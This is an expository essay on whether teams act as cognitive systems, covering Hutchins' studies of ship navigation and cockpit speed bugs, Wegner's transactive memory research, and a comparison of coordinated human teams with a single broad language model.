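# Teams as cognitive systems: distributed cognition, transactive memory and the comparison with a single broad AI

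## The claim that a team can think as one system

Some researchers in psychology, anthropology and organisation studies treat a working team as a cognitive system. A cognitive system is anything that takes in, stores, transforms and uses information to guide action, whatever it is made of. Researchers have studied ship crews, airline cockpits, couples and work groups in this way. They hold that the members of a good team share routines, know who knows what, and rely on instruments and written records for part of the thinking.

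This older research has a new use in comparing teams with large language models. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and stores what it learns, including medicine, law and chemistry, in one set of numerical weights. Human institutions spread the same knowledge across many people, who have to find each other, talk, and reconcile their advice. Here, "breadth advantage" means the benefit that one system supposedly gains from holding many specialties itself, without coordinating separate experts. Doubters reply that good teams already work as one system, so the model should be compared with the best team rather than the best individual doctor or lawyer.

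Few people dispute that large language models store a great deal of knowledge in their weights. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes current models as having superhuman long-term memory, because they have memorised so many facts that they predict words an average reader could not. The paper's concern is that this makes them poor models of human readers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) suggests how a model that learns from many specialists might outdo each of them. If the specialists make independent errors, the errors can cancel out. If they know different subjects, the model can answer each question as the specialist in that subject would. If a question is new to all of them, the model may be able to compose an answer from several fields at once. Only this last ability goes beyond what a good reference library and librarian could offer,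 and it is the hardest to establish.

Some AI researchers do not see breadth as the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, argues that the field should aim for systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks and should accept specialisation as necessary. Its argument is about goals and does not settle how much an existing broad system gains from its breadth.

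### Where breadth fits among Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Companies and academic fields are also collective intelligences, but none comes near Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence, which is to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including organisations.

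*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, argues that breadth is not a special advantage of groups. A collective can speed up only work that divides into parallel parts, has more communication overhead between those parts, and cannot produce any single item as fast as a comparable fast mind. The fast mind should therefore match the collective at every task. A group can gain range by recruiting people with different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also hold that variety and try different approaches at different times.

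When Bostrom's book appeared, a single system with the range of a whole team was hypothetical. Language models now have that range, but it is an open question whether they use it as well as a team does. Bostrom distinguishes speed from quality, and breadth can improve both. It can make a system faster by sparing it the meetings and phone calls a team needs, and it can improve the quality of the system's thinking by letting it find connections that no group of specialists would find in practice.

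How much a collective gains from extra members is uncertain. In the comments under the guide, Phil Goetz reported that by his own count, from four lists of significant advances, output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that scientists cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done and that each new one in his field was far harder than the last. Goetz had not put his analysis online, and the decline he reported fits both explanations. Still, small teams also face the problem he described, in which somebody has knowledge that nobody else can find.

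The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from Bostrom's book, and it means superiority great enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the standard depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Other people's ability to organise is part of that situation, so the strength of human teams affects how much superiority the holder would need.

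### Four steps, and the time they take

A patient has fluid in her lungs from heart failure, and she also has chronic kidney disease. Diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys pass more water, will clear her lungs. But too high a dose can dehydrate her and further damage her kidneys, while too low a dose leaves her short of breath.

The hospital first has to *hold* the relevant knowledge, which means its staff must include someone who understands heart failure and someone who understands kidney damage. The junior doctor on the night ward then has to *locate* it by recognising that the case needs a kidney specialist and knowing whom to call. The specialist's judgement has to *transfer* to the ward in a usable form before the next dose is due. A note that reads "monitor renal function" may be correct but unhelpful. Finally, somebody has to *combine* the two specialists' knowledge into a single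 plan, since either of them working alone might have written a worse one. The plan needs a dose, a schedule of blood tests and a point at which to change course.

A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong dose, so the team's mistake cannot be identified from the outcome alone. A hospital with skilled specialists but a bad telephone list needs a different remedy from one whose specialists talk constantly but never agree on a plan.

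A single language model avoids part of this work because it has knowledge of both specialties and does not need to consult a colleague. But it still has to retrieve the right facts for this patient and combine them. If it gives the textbook treatment for heart failure followed by the textbook treatment for kidney disease, it has the knowledge but has failed to combine it.

Research on teams of AI models shows why it helps to separate locating an expert from deferring to one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, so failure to locate the expert cannot explain the loss. The members drifted towards a compromise when they should have deferred, and larger teams did worse. The paper contrasts this with the behaviour of human teams, so the figures do not apply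 to a hospital ward. They do show that coordination can reduce performance even among machines that exchange messages almost instantly.

Speed needs its own measure, because a team can complete all four steps correctly but finish after the patient has got worse. Adding people often does little to make a team faster. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Organisations partly get round this by planning ahead. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react as fast as any individual would, and any intelligence the company adds comes from managers having decided months earlier where staff should stand and what they should do. A hospital's emergency protocols similarly make a team fast in the cases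 that somebody foresaw.

### Three strengths of the claim

The statement that a team thinks as one system can mean quite different things.

In its weakest version, the claim means that teams process information. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treated the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a "cognitive and computational system" in this sense. To support the claim, a researcher has to describe what information comes in, what form it takes at each stage, who or what changes it, and which action follows. Researchers can clearly produce such descriptions, but it is harder to establish whether they explain anything that an account of the individual members would leave out.

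A stronger version of the claim is that teams have cognitive properties that nobody can infer from their members alone. Suppose three people each judge a type of case correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If they vote, the majority is right whenever all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which comes to 78.4% of the time. If they always defer to the most senior member, the group is right 70% of the time. Predicting how a group will perform therefore requires knowing how it is organised as well as what its members are like. Hutchins made the same general point.

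Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* mainly targets a 2010 paper by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, who require group cognition to arise from interaction among members with different roles and exclude mere aggregation. A majority vote among three people fails their test, since anyone who knows each voter's accuracy and the voting rule can calculate the group's accuracy in advance. One of their examples of problem solving through interaction is the network of footpaths that people wear into a lawn. Each walker prefers ground that others have already walked on, which deepens the track for the next walker. Under the right conditions, the network comes close to the shortest set of paths connecting all the buildings, although no walker is trying to solve that hard mathematical problem.

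Under either reading, researchers can test whether a group's performance changes when its members stay the same but work together differently.

The strongest version of the claim is that teams have minds. On Ludwig's account, this would require the group itself, as well as its members, to literally have states such as beliefs and intentions. In his view, division of labour is not enough to show this, so coauthors who divide up the chapters of a book do not thereby show that the group is thinking. Bryce Huebner defends the idea of group minds but expects real groups to meet his criteria only rarely, according to Tollefsen's *Macrocognition*, a review of his 2014 book of the same name. Huebner treats having a mind as a matter of degree and offers the honeybee colony as a minimal case.

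Readers therefore have to check which version of the claim each finding about teams supports. A recording of sailors passing compass bearings to a plotter is good evidence that the team processes information. If a crew that trained together beats an equally skilled crew of strangers, that is evidence that organisation matters, but neither result is evidence that the team has a mind. The comparison with AI systems depends on the two weaker versions, because a surgical team could outperform a language model on difficult cases without having a mind beyond those of its members.

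### From the crowd mind to testable theories

People wrote about group minds long before anyone had evidence of this sort. Wilson (2005), in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, traces a tradition of collective psychology that ran from about 1870 to 1920 and started in Europe after the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871. Its writers believed the crowd was a new social entity, and they also applied the word to trade unions and whole electorates. Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895), the most enduring book of the tradition, described crowds as emotional, unconscious and potentially uncontrollable. Emile Durkheim, Wilhelm Wundt and William McDougall took a more favorable view, and credited groups with cultural achievements that no individual could reach. A version of the idea also appeared in biology, where the entomologist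 William Morton Wheeler wrote about the ant colony as an organism in 1911.

The American psychologist Floyd Allport made the classic case against the group mind in *Social Psychology* (1924), calling the idea "the group fallacy". He argued that consciousness depends on a nervous system, and a crowd has none of its own. He also argued that the group mind failed as an explanation. Saying that a mob riots because crowds are irrational by nature is circular, and it cannot account for differences between crowds. He found no group mind in the army either. A soldier on leave keeps his "army personality" because it consists of his own habits. According to Tollefsen, the group mind lost its standing with the rise of behaviourism, which restricted psychology to observable behaviour, and of operationalism, which required scientists to define a concept by the procedure for measuring it.

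Allport's argument is strong against group consciousness but much weaker against the more modest claims. He accepted that people in a crowd act as they would not act alone, because each responds to the others, and he said that adding up the reactions of isolated individuals explains nothing. But he refused to attribute the result to anything beyond the individuals.

Wilson separates the hypothesis that groups have minds from what he calls the social manifestation thesis, which is that individuals have some psychological properties that appear only when they belong to a certain kind of group. He thinks many early writers needed only the second claim, but moved from one to the other without noticing. Maurice Halbwachs, the sociologist who gave collective memory its name, wrote that a family has the capacity to remember, and then mostly described how family traditions shape what each relative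 remembers.

The idea returned in the 1980s and 1990s with narrower claims. Daniel Wegner proposed in the mid-1980s that couples divide the work of remembering and keep track of who remembers what. In 1993 Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts described how crews on aircraft carrier decks anticipate one another's actions, and Hutchins's study of navigation followed two years later. Unlike the crowd mind, these proposals can be tested. An experimenter can question two partners separately, count what they recall together, or pair each of them with a stranger and see whether their memory suffers. It has proved harder to tell whether the pair's result is more than its members' separate contributions. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of research on couples and other small groups, lists measuring genuine emergence among the core challenges that Wegner's theory still faces.

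## Cognition spread across people and instruments

Edwin Hutchins began the research behind *Cognition in the Wild* intending to study how individuals think at work. In 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, he talked his way onto the navigation bridge of a ship. Hutchins writes that he realised only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that several people shared the thinking.

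Hutchins developed an approach called distributed cognition, which studies people, their instruments and their records as one cognitive system. It takes its questions from the psychology of individuals. Psychologists ask in what form a person holds information, and how the mind changes it and combines it with other information to produce an action. They have to infer the answers from careful experiments because they can't see inside a person's head. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* applies the same questions to an airline crew and its equipment, where researchers can observe some of the answers directly, for example by filming a dial or recording a spoken number.

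Hutchins uses the term "representational state" for information as it exists in a medium at a given moment, such as a voice, a pencil line or somebody's memory. When information passes from one medium to another during a task, he counts that as computation. This can happen inside one person, between two people, or between a person and an artifact, meaning a made object that carries or transforms information, such as a chart or a gauge.

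He also separates what a system works out from how it does so, a distinction he took from the vision scientist David Marr. Every technical form of navigation has to establish where the vessel is, and one description fits them all at that level. They differ in the media they use to do it. A Navy crew draws lines on a chart. Traditional Micronesian navigators, who cross open ocean without instruments, watch an island to the side of their route against the movement of the sun and stars, and imagine one if no island is there.

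### One position fix

On a long passage, one person usually navigates alone. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins) explains that when a ship enters or leaves port, the work may be more than any one person can do, so a team takes over. Hutchins's book describes a helicopter transport under the pseudonym *Palau*. Its team of up to ten people usually fixes the ship's position every three minutes, following steps that Keller and Bazerman (1996) set out in *Review Symposium*.

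The team has already chosen three landmarks when the cycle starts. Two sailors stand outside, one on each side of the ship, each with an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which uses a spinning wheel to find true north. On a signal over the intercom, each sailor finds a landmark, lines up the sight and reads off a bearing, say 157 degrees. This reduces the view of a tower on a crowded shoreline to three digits that the sailor can easily pass on by voice.

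On the bridge, the recorder hears the digits, writes them in the log and repeats them aloud. The spoken digits reach only people who are listening at that moment, but anyone who later doubts a number can check it in the log.

The plotter then sets the number on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, lays it on the chart and draws a line through the landmark. The ship must lie somewhere on that line. A second line crosses the first at a point, and a third nearly always misses that point slightly, which leaves a small triangle around the ship's position. The chart lets the plotter combine the readings with a pencil. Without it, somebody would have to solve equations. If a landmark lies at *(a, b)*, measured east and north, and its bearing is *θ*, then the ship's position *(x, y)* satisfies

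(a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ.

Three bearings give three equations of this kind for two unknowns, one more than the team needs.

Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and from time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar and other readings. The plotter also projects where the ship should be at the next fix. The three-minute interval makes this easy, because the distance covered in yards is roughly the ship's speed in knots with two zeros added. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship making 12 knots covers about 12 × 2,000 ÷ 20 = 1,200 yards. The team uses the prediction to choose its next landmarks and to check the next fix.

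Hutchins argues that these tools change people's tasks rather than strengthen their mental abilities. The hoey lets the plotter match a number on a scale and draw along an edge, tasks people do well, without improving the plotter's trigonometry. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing alongside Keller and Bazerman, took this to be the book's central point. On his reading, thinking consists of moving a problem from one medium to another until only easy tasks remain.

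### How the crew catches mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams at work aboard several ships, recording sound on two and filming on another. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but they made errors at what Seifert and Hutchins call surprisingly high rates. The teams caught virtually all of these errors before they could affect the ship's course. The paper doesn't report the rates, so readers cannot work out how much safer a team was than a lone navigator would have been.

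Some errors show up in the geometry of the plot. If the recorder writes 175 for 157, the line swings by 18 degrees and, with the landmark two nautical miles away, passes about 1,250 yards from the ship. With only two bearings, the plotter would still get a clean crossing, but in the wrong place. A third line exposes the mistake because the three lines form a triangle that is far too big.

Ship navigation teams catch errors partly because their members know each other's jobs. According to Seifert and Hutchins, to catch an error someone must be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it as wrong, and be paying attention. It also helps to look at the information differently from the person who produced it. Sailors in these teams begin by taking bearings and move up to the jobs that process them, so whoever receives a piece of information has usually once had the job of producing it.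 Seifert and Hutchins add that this overlap does not seem intentional.

Having done the junior job also helps a senior sailor work out why a mistake happened. In one case, a novice had to say how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by 16:00. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbour entrance. He measured how far it could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw at once that the novice had worked out how far the ship could go in four hours and forgotten that it must also come back. To use invented numbers, if the ship had been making 10 knots and was already 10 miles out, it would have turned at 40 miles and got home at 19:00. It should have turned at 13:30, 25 miles out.

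Crews always include learners, because experienced people leave and their replacements can learn much of the teamwork only on the job. Seifert and Hutchins therefore treat some error as unavoidable and ask how a team can learn from it.

The overlap leaves gaps. The sailors outside tend to treat a bearing as three digits to report rather than a direction, so they pass on numbers they could have recognised as implausible. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving them a display of the full compass circle. But a sailor who knows roughly what the reading should be may see what he expects, and the team would lose some of the benefit of having two people look at the same number differently.

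Some ships assign one qualified navigator to be the evaluator, who watches but does no calculations. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, and errors are often found later than they would be if people checked each step as they went. Seifert and Hutchins know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

### When the gyrocompass failed

All this assumes that the equipment works. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) follows a team that lost its gyrocompass in an engineering breakdown while the ship was entering harbour. Without a gyrocompass, a sight gives only the landmark's angle from the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, somebody has to add that angle to the ship's magnetic compass heading, then correct for the ship's own magnetism and for the gap between magnetic and true north. If the compass reads 30 degrees, the corrections are 2 and 13 degrees, and the landmark lies 115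 degrees from the bow, the true bearing is 30 + 2 + 13 + 115 = 160 degrees. The team has to do this sum three times for a three-line fix, while the ship keeps moving and its heading may change.

The team first tried different ways of doing the sums and sharing them, in what Hutchins describes as a rather chaotic search. It then settled into a stable arrangement that looked, in retrospect, like the work of a good designer. Some of the changes were deliberate, but Hutchins argues that nobody designed the most important part, the division of the mental work, which arose as each person adapted to what his own task seemed to demand. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

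More cautiously, the arrangement was already working before anyone could have described it, much as walkers can wear an efficient network of paths into a lawn without planning one. The episode is evidence that organisation matters, but it comes from one crew, with no comparison with a crew that stopped for two minutes to plan. Time matters a good deal to a ship in a narrow channel, and we don't know whether planning would have led the crew to the same arrangement sooner.

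### Landing an MD-80

Hutchins's other well-known case involves only two people and relies more on instruments. An airliner's wings suit fast flight and cannot hold the aircraft up at low speed. As the pilots slow down to land, they extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, in stages, to make the wing larger and give it more lift. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. Well below that speed the aircraft stalls, meaning the wing abruptly stops producing enough lift. The pilots cannot simply extend everything early, because fast air puts a heavy load on the flaps. They therefore have to make each change at about the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

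Hutchins's example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, checklists and systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when neither is very busy, the pilot who isn't flying checks the gross weight, which is 121,600 pounds in this example. The cockpit has a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot turns to the card for 122,000. It lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. Each card has the speeds for its weight printed on it, so the pilot can find them without calculating anything.

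The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Ten or fifteen minutes later, as the aircraft slows and the pointer approaches the first bug, the pilot flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the handle.

By then the same speeds exist in several places, and they last for very different lengths of time.

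| Where the speeds are | How long they last | What they are good for |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | The life of the aircraft | Finding the speeds for any weight |
| Card on display | The rest of the flight | Checking the speeds and the weight behind them |
| Spoken numbers | A moment | Reaching a pilot whose eyes are busy |
| Bugs on both dials | This approach | Comparing actual speed with the limits at a glance |
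| The pilots' memories | Unknown | Noticing that a speed looks odd for this weight |

A fifth marker, orange and inside the instrument, shows the target speed the crew has chosen. On the final approach, the second pilot has to speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots off that target. The base of the orange marker is about ten knots wide on this part of the dial. When the target is 128 knots, the base covers 123 to 133, so the pilot can check that the speed is within five knots by seeing whether the pointer touches it, without subtracting.

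The designers did not intend this. The engineer who specified the equivalent instrument for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification did not set the width of the base. The draughtsmen had made it wide enough to find easily and narrow enough never to hide more than one large tick on the scale.

Hutchins thinks it is wrong to call speed bugs memory aids, as people usually do, because they don't improve the pilot's memory. Without bugs, a pilot would have to recall 177, read the dial and compare the two numbers, but with them the pilot looks to see whether a pointer is close to a marker. The speeds are still stored and retrieved when the crew needs them, but mostly on paper and on the rim of a dial. Hutchins therefore says that the cockpit remembers its speeds and that the bugs are part of how it does so.

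Hutchins argues that a complete theory of human memory would still leave out much of how a crew gets its speeds right, and that designers who think only about the individual pilot will make avoidable mistakes. A sceptic can object that the speed bugs do not remember anything, just as a shopping list does not. They do nothing until a trained pilot looks at them, and Hutchins himself says that the pilot has to remember which wing setting goes with which bug. Whether such a system has a mind is a separate dispute, and his practical argument does not depend on it.

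Hutchins gives an example of such a mistake in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA. Many newer cockpits replaced the round airspeed dial with a tape, a strip that shows the current speed accurately. Ordinary psychology predicts that the tape should be as useful as the dial. But the dial always showed the aircraft's whole range of speeds, so a pilot could tell from the corner of an eye whether the aircraft was fast or slow. A pilot has to look straight at the tape. Hutchins reports that many pilots disliked the tapes without being able to explain why, and that investigators had linked at least one fatal accident to loss of speed awareness with a tape. This evidence is suggestive, but far from a measured difference in safety.

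New equipment can also take over mental work from pilots. Suppose a controller wants an aircraft 10,000 feet lower by a point 30 nautical miles ahead. At 360 knots it covers six miles a minute and gets there in five minutes, so it must descend at 2,000 feet a minute. Pilots of older jets such as the DC-10 did this calculation in their heads. In some Boeing cockpits, a green arc on the moving map shows where the aircraft will reach the chosen altitude. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls just short of the point. The pilot has done no division and the aircraft's computer has no record of the controller's instruction, so neither did the whole calculation.

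### When every copy is wrong

During the final checks, each pilot compares the bugs on their own dial with the other pilot's bugs and with the card. If one of them has set 172 instead of 177, they will probably notice. Hutchins calls the cockpit "a surprisingly redundant system", which is true for slips of this kind.

The checks give much less protection against a wrong weight. If the second pilot has picked the wrong card, the spoken speeds and both sets of bugs are all wrong, but they still match. The speed a wing needs rises with the square root of the weight it carries, so an aircraft that really weighs 134,000 pounds should land at about 128 × √(134 ÷ 122), or 134 knots. A crew using the 122,000-pound card would see the pointer where they expected it but come in six knots too slow.

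The crew could still catch the mistake by comparing the weight printed on the card with the aircraft's gross weight on the fuel panel. The comparison is easy because they normally post the card a few inches below the panel. It would not help if the weight on the panel were wrong too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot copies a speed wrongly on one approach in 100, and three independent checks each catch 90% of these slips. One approach in 100,000 then goes ahead with a copying error. Suppose also that the weight used to work out the speed is wrong on one approach in 1,000. If the checks only compare copies, they miss all of these errors, which are then 100 times as common as undetected copying errors. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly reduce the total.

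The position fix has a similar weakness. If the gyrocompass is off by two degrees, so are all three bearings. Usually this makes the triangle larger, so the crew can see the error. But if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single point, even though the ship is somewhere else.

In both cases, a source with different faults helps. A mariner posting in the gCaptain forum's thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* confirmed that Hutchins's description matched the work he had seen on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. He added that a separate team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly fell. The radar plot had different faults because it did not depend on anyone reading the right digits through a sight.

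The same distinction applies to a procedure that a major airline introduced in the late 1980s to stop crews flying at the wrong altitude. One pilot enters the new altitude, announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other reads it aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to catch an error, compared with four in the standard procedure. He counts them from a diagram, though, and several only compare the display with something a pilot has just read from it. The most valuable check may be the older habit of both pilots listening to the controller whenever they can, because it gives the second pilot separate grounds for thinking that the number is wrong.

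In 2011, Henriqson and colleagues extended Hutchins's approach from how cockpits remember speeds to how they calculate them, and to why errors in the calculation, in the words of the paper's title, "are so hard to detect". Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argue that both Hutchins's study and Henriqson's left something out. They recorded pilots in simulators, listened to the debriefings after their twice-yearly assessments, and had pilots comment on recordings of their own flying. Much of what they found was bodily habit, in which one movement leads to the next. The habits became visible when pilots flew more than one type of aircraft, because pilots could begin a sequence learned in one cockpit while flying another where it did not fit.

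This is a serious correction to Hutchins's account of the MD-80, which puts much of the memory on cards and dials and could lead a reader to conclude that any competent pilot can walk in and use it. If Roth and colleagues are right, part of the memory is in trained movements that suit one particular cockpit, and the memory can fail even with every card and bug in place. Hutchins had already moved in a similar direction. For the project *Robust Embodied Navigation*, which led to a book chapter in 2006, he returned to his old films of ship crews to test whether their ability to cope with disturbances comes partly from how they use their bodies.

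Checks must also be carried out to be useful. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* re-examines the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not make cross-checks that seemed obvious afterwards. The paper considers why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time, and argues that removing people from the bridge is a premature response to such accidents.

Automation can also erode the skills that a backup relies on. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of cybersecurity at sea, asked 16 military mariners how they would respond to an incident. Ten wanted extra people on the navigation team, as Navy ships already have in harbour. Five said they were uncomfortable operating without GPS, and several thought that reliance on electronic navigation had weakened the traditional skills they would have to fall back on. These are opinions from a small group, not observed performance,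 but they suggest that the overlap Hutchins saw in the 1980s has to be maintained.

### How far the observations reach

Hutchins's descriptions of what crews do are hard to dismiss. He had years of experience in ocean navigation, held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. The dialogue in *Cognition in the Wild* comes from recordings of real events.

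The cockpit paper rests on weaker evidence. Hutchins calls it "a somewhat stylized account" because real examples would have overwhelmed readers with technical detail, and he does not identify the manuals he drew on because their owners treat them as confidential. In all his flights, he never saw a crew fail to compute and set its approach speeds, so his account of how the system guards against failure relies largely on reasoning about which errors the checks could catch.

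To show that overlapping knowledge makes a navigation team safer, a researcher would need to compare similar teams with and without it in the same harbour, and count the errors each team failed to catch. Neither the ship studies nor the cockpit paper makes this comparison. They explain in detail how a team could outperform its members, but do not measure the size of the gain.

A further limit is that the tasks are among the most standardised that people do. Regulations, manuals and centuries of instrument-making have already settled who needs which number and who will supply it, so a sailor with a bearing to report knows whom to tell. Latour, who admired the book, noted that critics could say Hutchins had explained how sailors apply routine knowledge but nothing about the people who produced it, such as Galileo or Mercator. Latour thought historians of science had already answered this by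 showing that discoveries also come from groups and their instruments, and he faulted Hutchins for not using their work. The nearest thing to an unfamiliar problem on the ships is the loss of the gyrocompass. Even then, the crew knew what they had to work out and had lost only their usual way of doing it.

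## Knowing who knows what

Unlike a Navy crew, most groups have no manual specifying who needs which information. In a blackout, one partner in a couple can find the candles by asking the other, though they have probably never discussed who should remember where they are. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory system" for the way a group's members divide up remembering, together with their knowledge of who remembers what.

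### Linked computers

Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, explain transactive memory by comparing people to computers that start out separate and later begin to share. Nothing connects people's brains, so they can't read from and write to the same store, as some computers do. Each of the separate computers keeps its own files and adds a directory, a short record of what the others hold. In a couple, each partner's directory is a rough idea of what the other knows in detail.

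A directory is useful because it is much smaller than the knowledge it points to. Someone can know that her husband understands their pension without understanding pensions herself. But if the directory lists the wrong person or is out of date, she will ask somebody who can't help.

Wegner (1995) named three processes that matter in linking both computers and people's memories. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means giving new information to the member who should remember it. Retrieval coordination means using what members know about each other to plan how to find an item.

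Suppose three people run a small charity, and one of them, Priya, updates her directory of who knows what when she learns that her colleague Tom used to be an accountant. When a letter arrives from the tax office, she passes it to Tom without studying it, which is allocation. Months later a donor asks about tax relief, and Priya asks Tom instead of searching the files or asking everyone. This is retrieval coordination, and it works only if Tom read the letter.

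Allocation determines who holds a piece of knowledge, and the directory lets others locate it. The theory explains less about the other two steps, transferring knowledge and combining it. Tom may give Priya a correct answer that she misunderstands, or one that conflicts with what the third colleague has promised the donor.

Researchers often shorten the definition to a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) object in their review of the field, *Transactive Memory Systems*, that this leaves out too much. If all three people at the charity knew the same things, each could have a perfect directory and gain nothing by consulting it. The members also have to know different things, and to keep passing information along and asking for it. Lewis and Herndon add that members sometimes discover a link between what two of them know, producing knowledge neither had before. That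 would be combining knowledge in the full sense, whereas a good directory only puts the right people in contact.

### How people learn whom to ask

Strangers first rely on stereotypes, guessing what someone knows from sex, age and other visible traits. Wegner and his coauthors compare these guesses to a computer's default settings. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2003 experiment by Hollingshead and Fraidin in which people used gender stereotypes to infer what their partners knew, and these guesses affected who took responsibility for what. A wrong guess could come true this way, because a person who gets all the questions about cooking has a reason to learn the answers.

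Couples and colleagues also agree on who will handle what. The partner who agrees to pay the bills becomes the couple's source of financial information, even if both knew equally little at the start.

People also judge one another's expertise from what they see and hear. According to Wegner and colleagues, learning that a partner likes the zoo suggests that he or she may know about animals. They note that awareness of one's own ignorance is a weaker basis for judgement. For example, someone who knows nothing about cars will think almost anybody else is the expert.

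Finally, people keep track of who had access to information. If one partner took the call about a party, talked about it longest or spoke to the host most recently, the other will ask that partner when it starts. Wegner and colleagues compare this to the way scientists cite whoever discovered something first, has studied it longest or published on it most recently.

Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, hold that a group's directories should be accurate, shared by its members, and borne out by what members do. Each of these can fail separately. Everyone at the charity may agree that Tom is the tax expert when his knowledge is ten years out of date. Two people may each believe that the other is keeping the receipts. Or everyone may correctly regard Tom as the tax expert, but he forgets the deadline.

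People also need a reason to divide the work. In a 2001 experiment that Lewis and Herndon describe, pairs were more likely to split up the learning when the task rewarded them for remembering different things than when it rewarded them for remembering the same things.

### What a directory is worth

Suppose three colleagues need 60 facts about a client, and each can remember 20. If each remembers a different 20, the group can cover all 60, but it can also lose some of the gain from dividing its knowledge.

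If three people each remember 20 of 60 facts, chosen at random, the chance that all three miss a given fact is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Together they remember about 60 × (1 − 0.30) = 42 facts. If they divide the facts with no overlap, they remember all 60.

No single member can use all 60, though. She has 20 in her own head and has to get the other 40 from her colleagues. If she goes to the right person 80% of the time, and the answer reaches her intact 90% of the time, the number she can use is

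20 + (40 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 48.8,

or about 49. The missing 11 are a cost of coordination that someone who held all 60 facts alone would not pay.

The same sum can help decide what to fix first. If she always found the right person, she could use 20 + (40 × 0.9) = 56 facts. If every answer arrived intact but she still sometimes asked the wrong person, she could use 52. This team would gain more from a better directory than from clearer explanations, though a team with other numbers might not. The sum also treats each fact separately, so it doesn't cover questions whose answers depend on combining several facts.

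### Couples and strangers

The best-known early test of the theory is an experiment by Wegner, Raymond and Erber. They recruited 59 couples at a university in Texas who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. The partners had been close for about 20 months on average, but only 21% of the couples lived together.

The researchers kept some people with their partners and paired others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair had to memorise 64 underlined words or phrases in sentences such as "Yeasts reproduce by budding". The items came from seven areas, including science, food, history and television. The two people studied the same cards side by side for about eight minutes, without talking, and expected a joint test. In half of the conditions, the researchers told each person which topics to be "the expert" in. Everyone then spent five minutes on a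 jigsaw puzzle. Afterwards, the researchers separated the pairs and asked each person to write down what they remembered. A pair scored a point for every item that at least one of them recalled.

| | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Without assigned topics, partners remembered about four more items than strangers did. Wegner and colleagues call this result "not particularly robust". They had predicted its direction and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in that direction. The result was significant on that test but would have missed the usual 5% threshold on the more demanding two-tailed test.

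The paper also reports the strangers' averages inconsistently, first as 27.64 and 30.14 and later as 25.43 and 30.78. The first pair is probably right, because the test statistic printed beside the second pair fits a gap of about two and a half items much better than one of more than five.

Assigning topics had a much larger effect on couples, whose score fell by nearly eight items. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this from research on individual memory. When someone has organised material in one way, a new scheme interferes with the old one, so interference is a sign that the old scheme exists. The researchers concluded that the couples already had an unspoken division of topics, which the new assignments disrupted.

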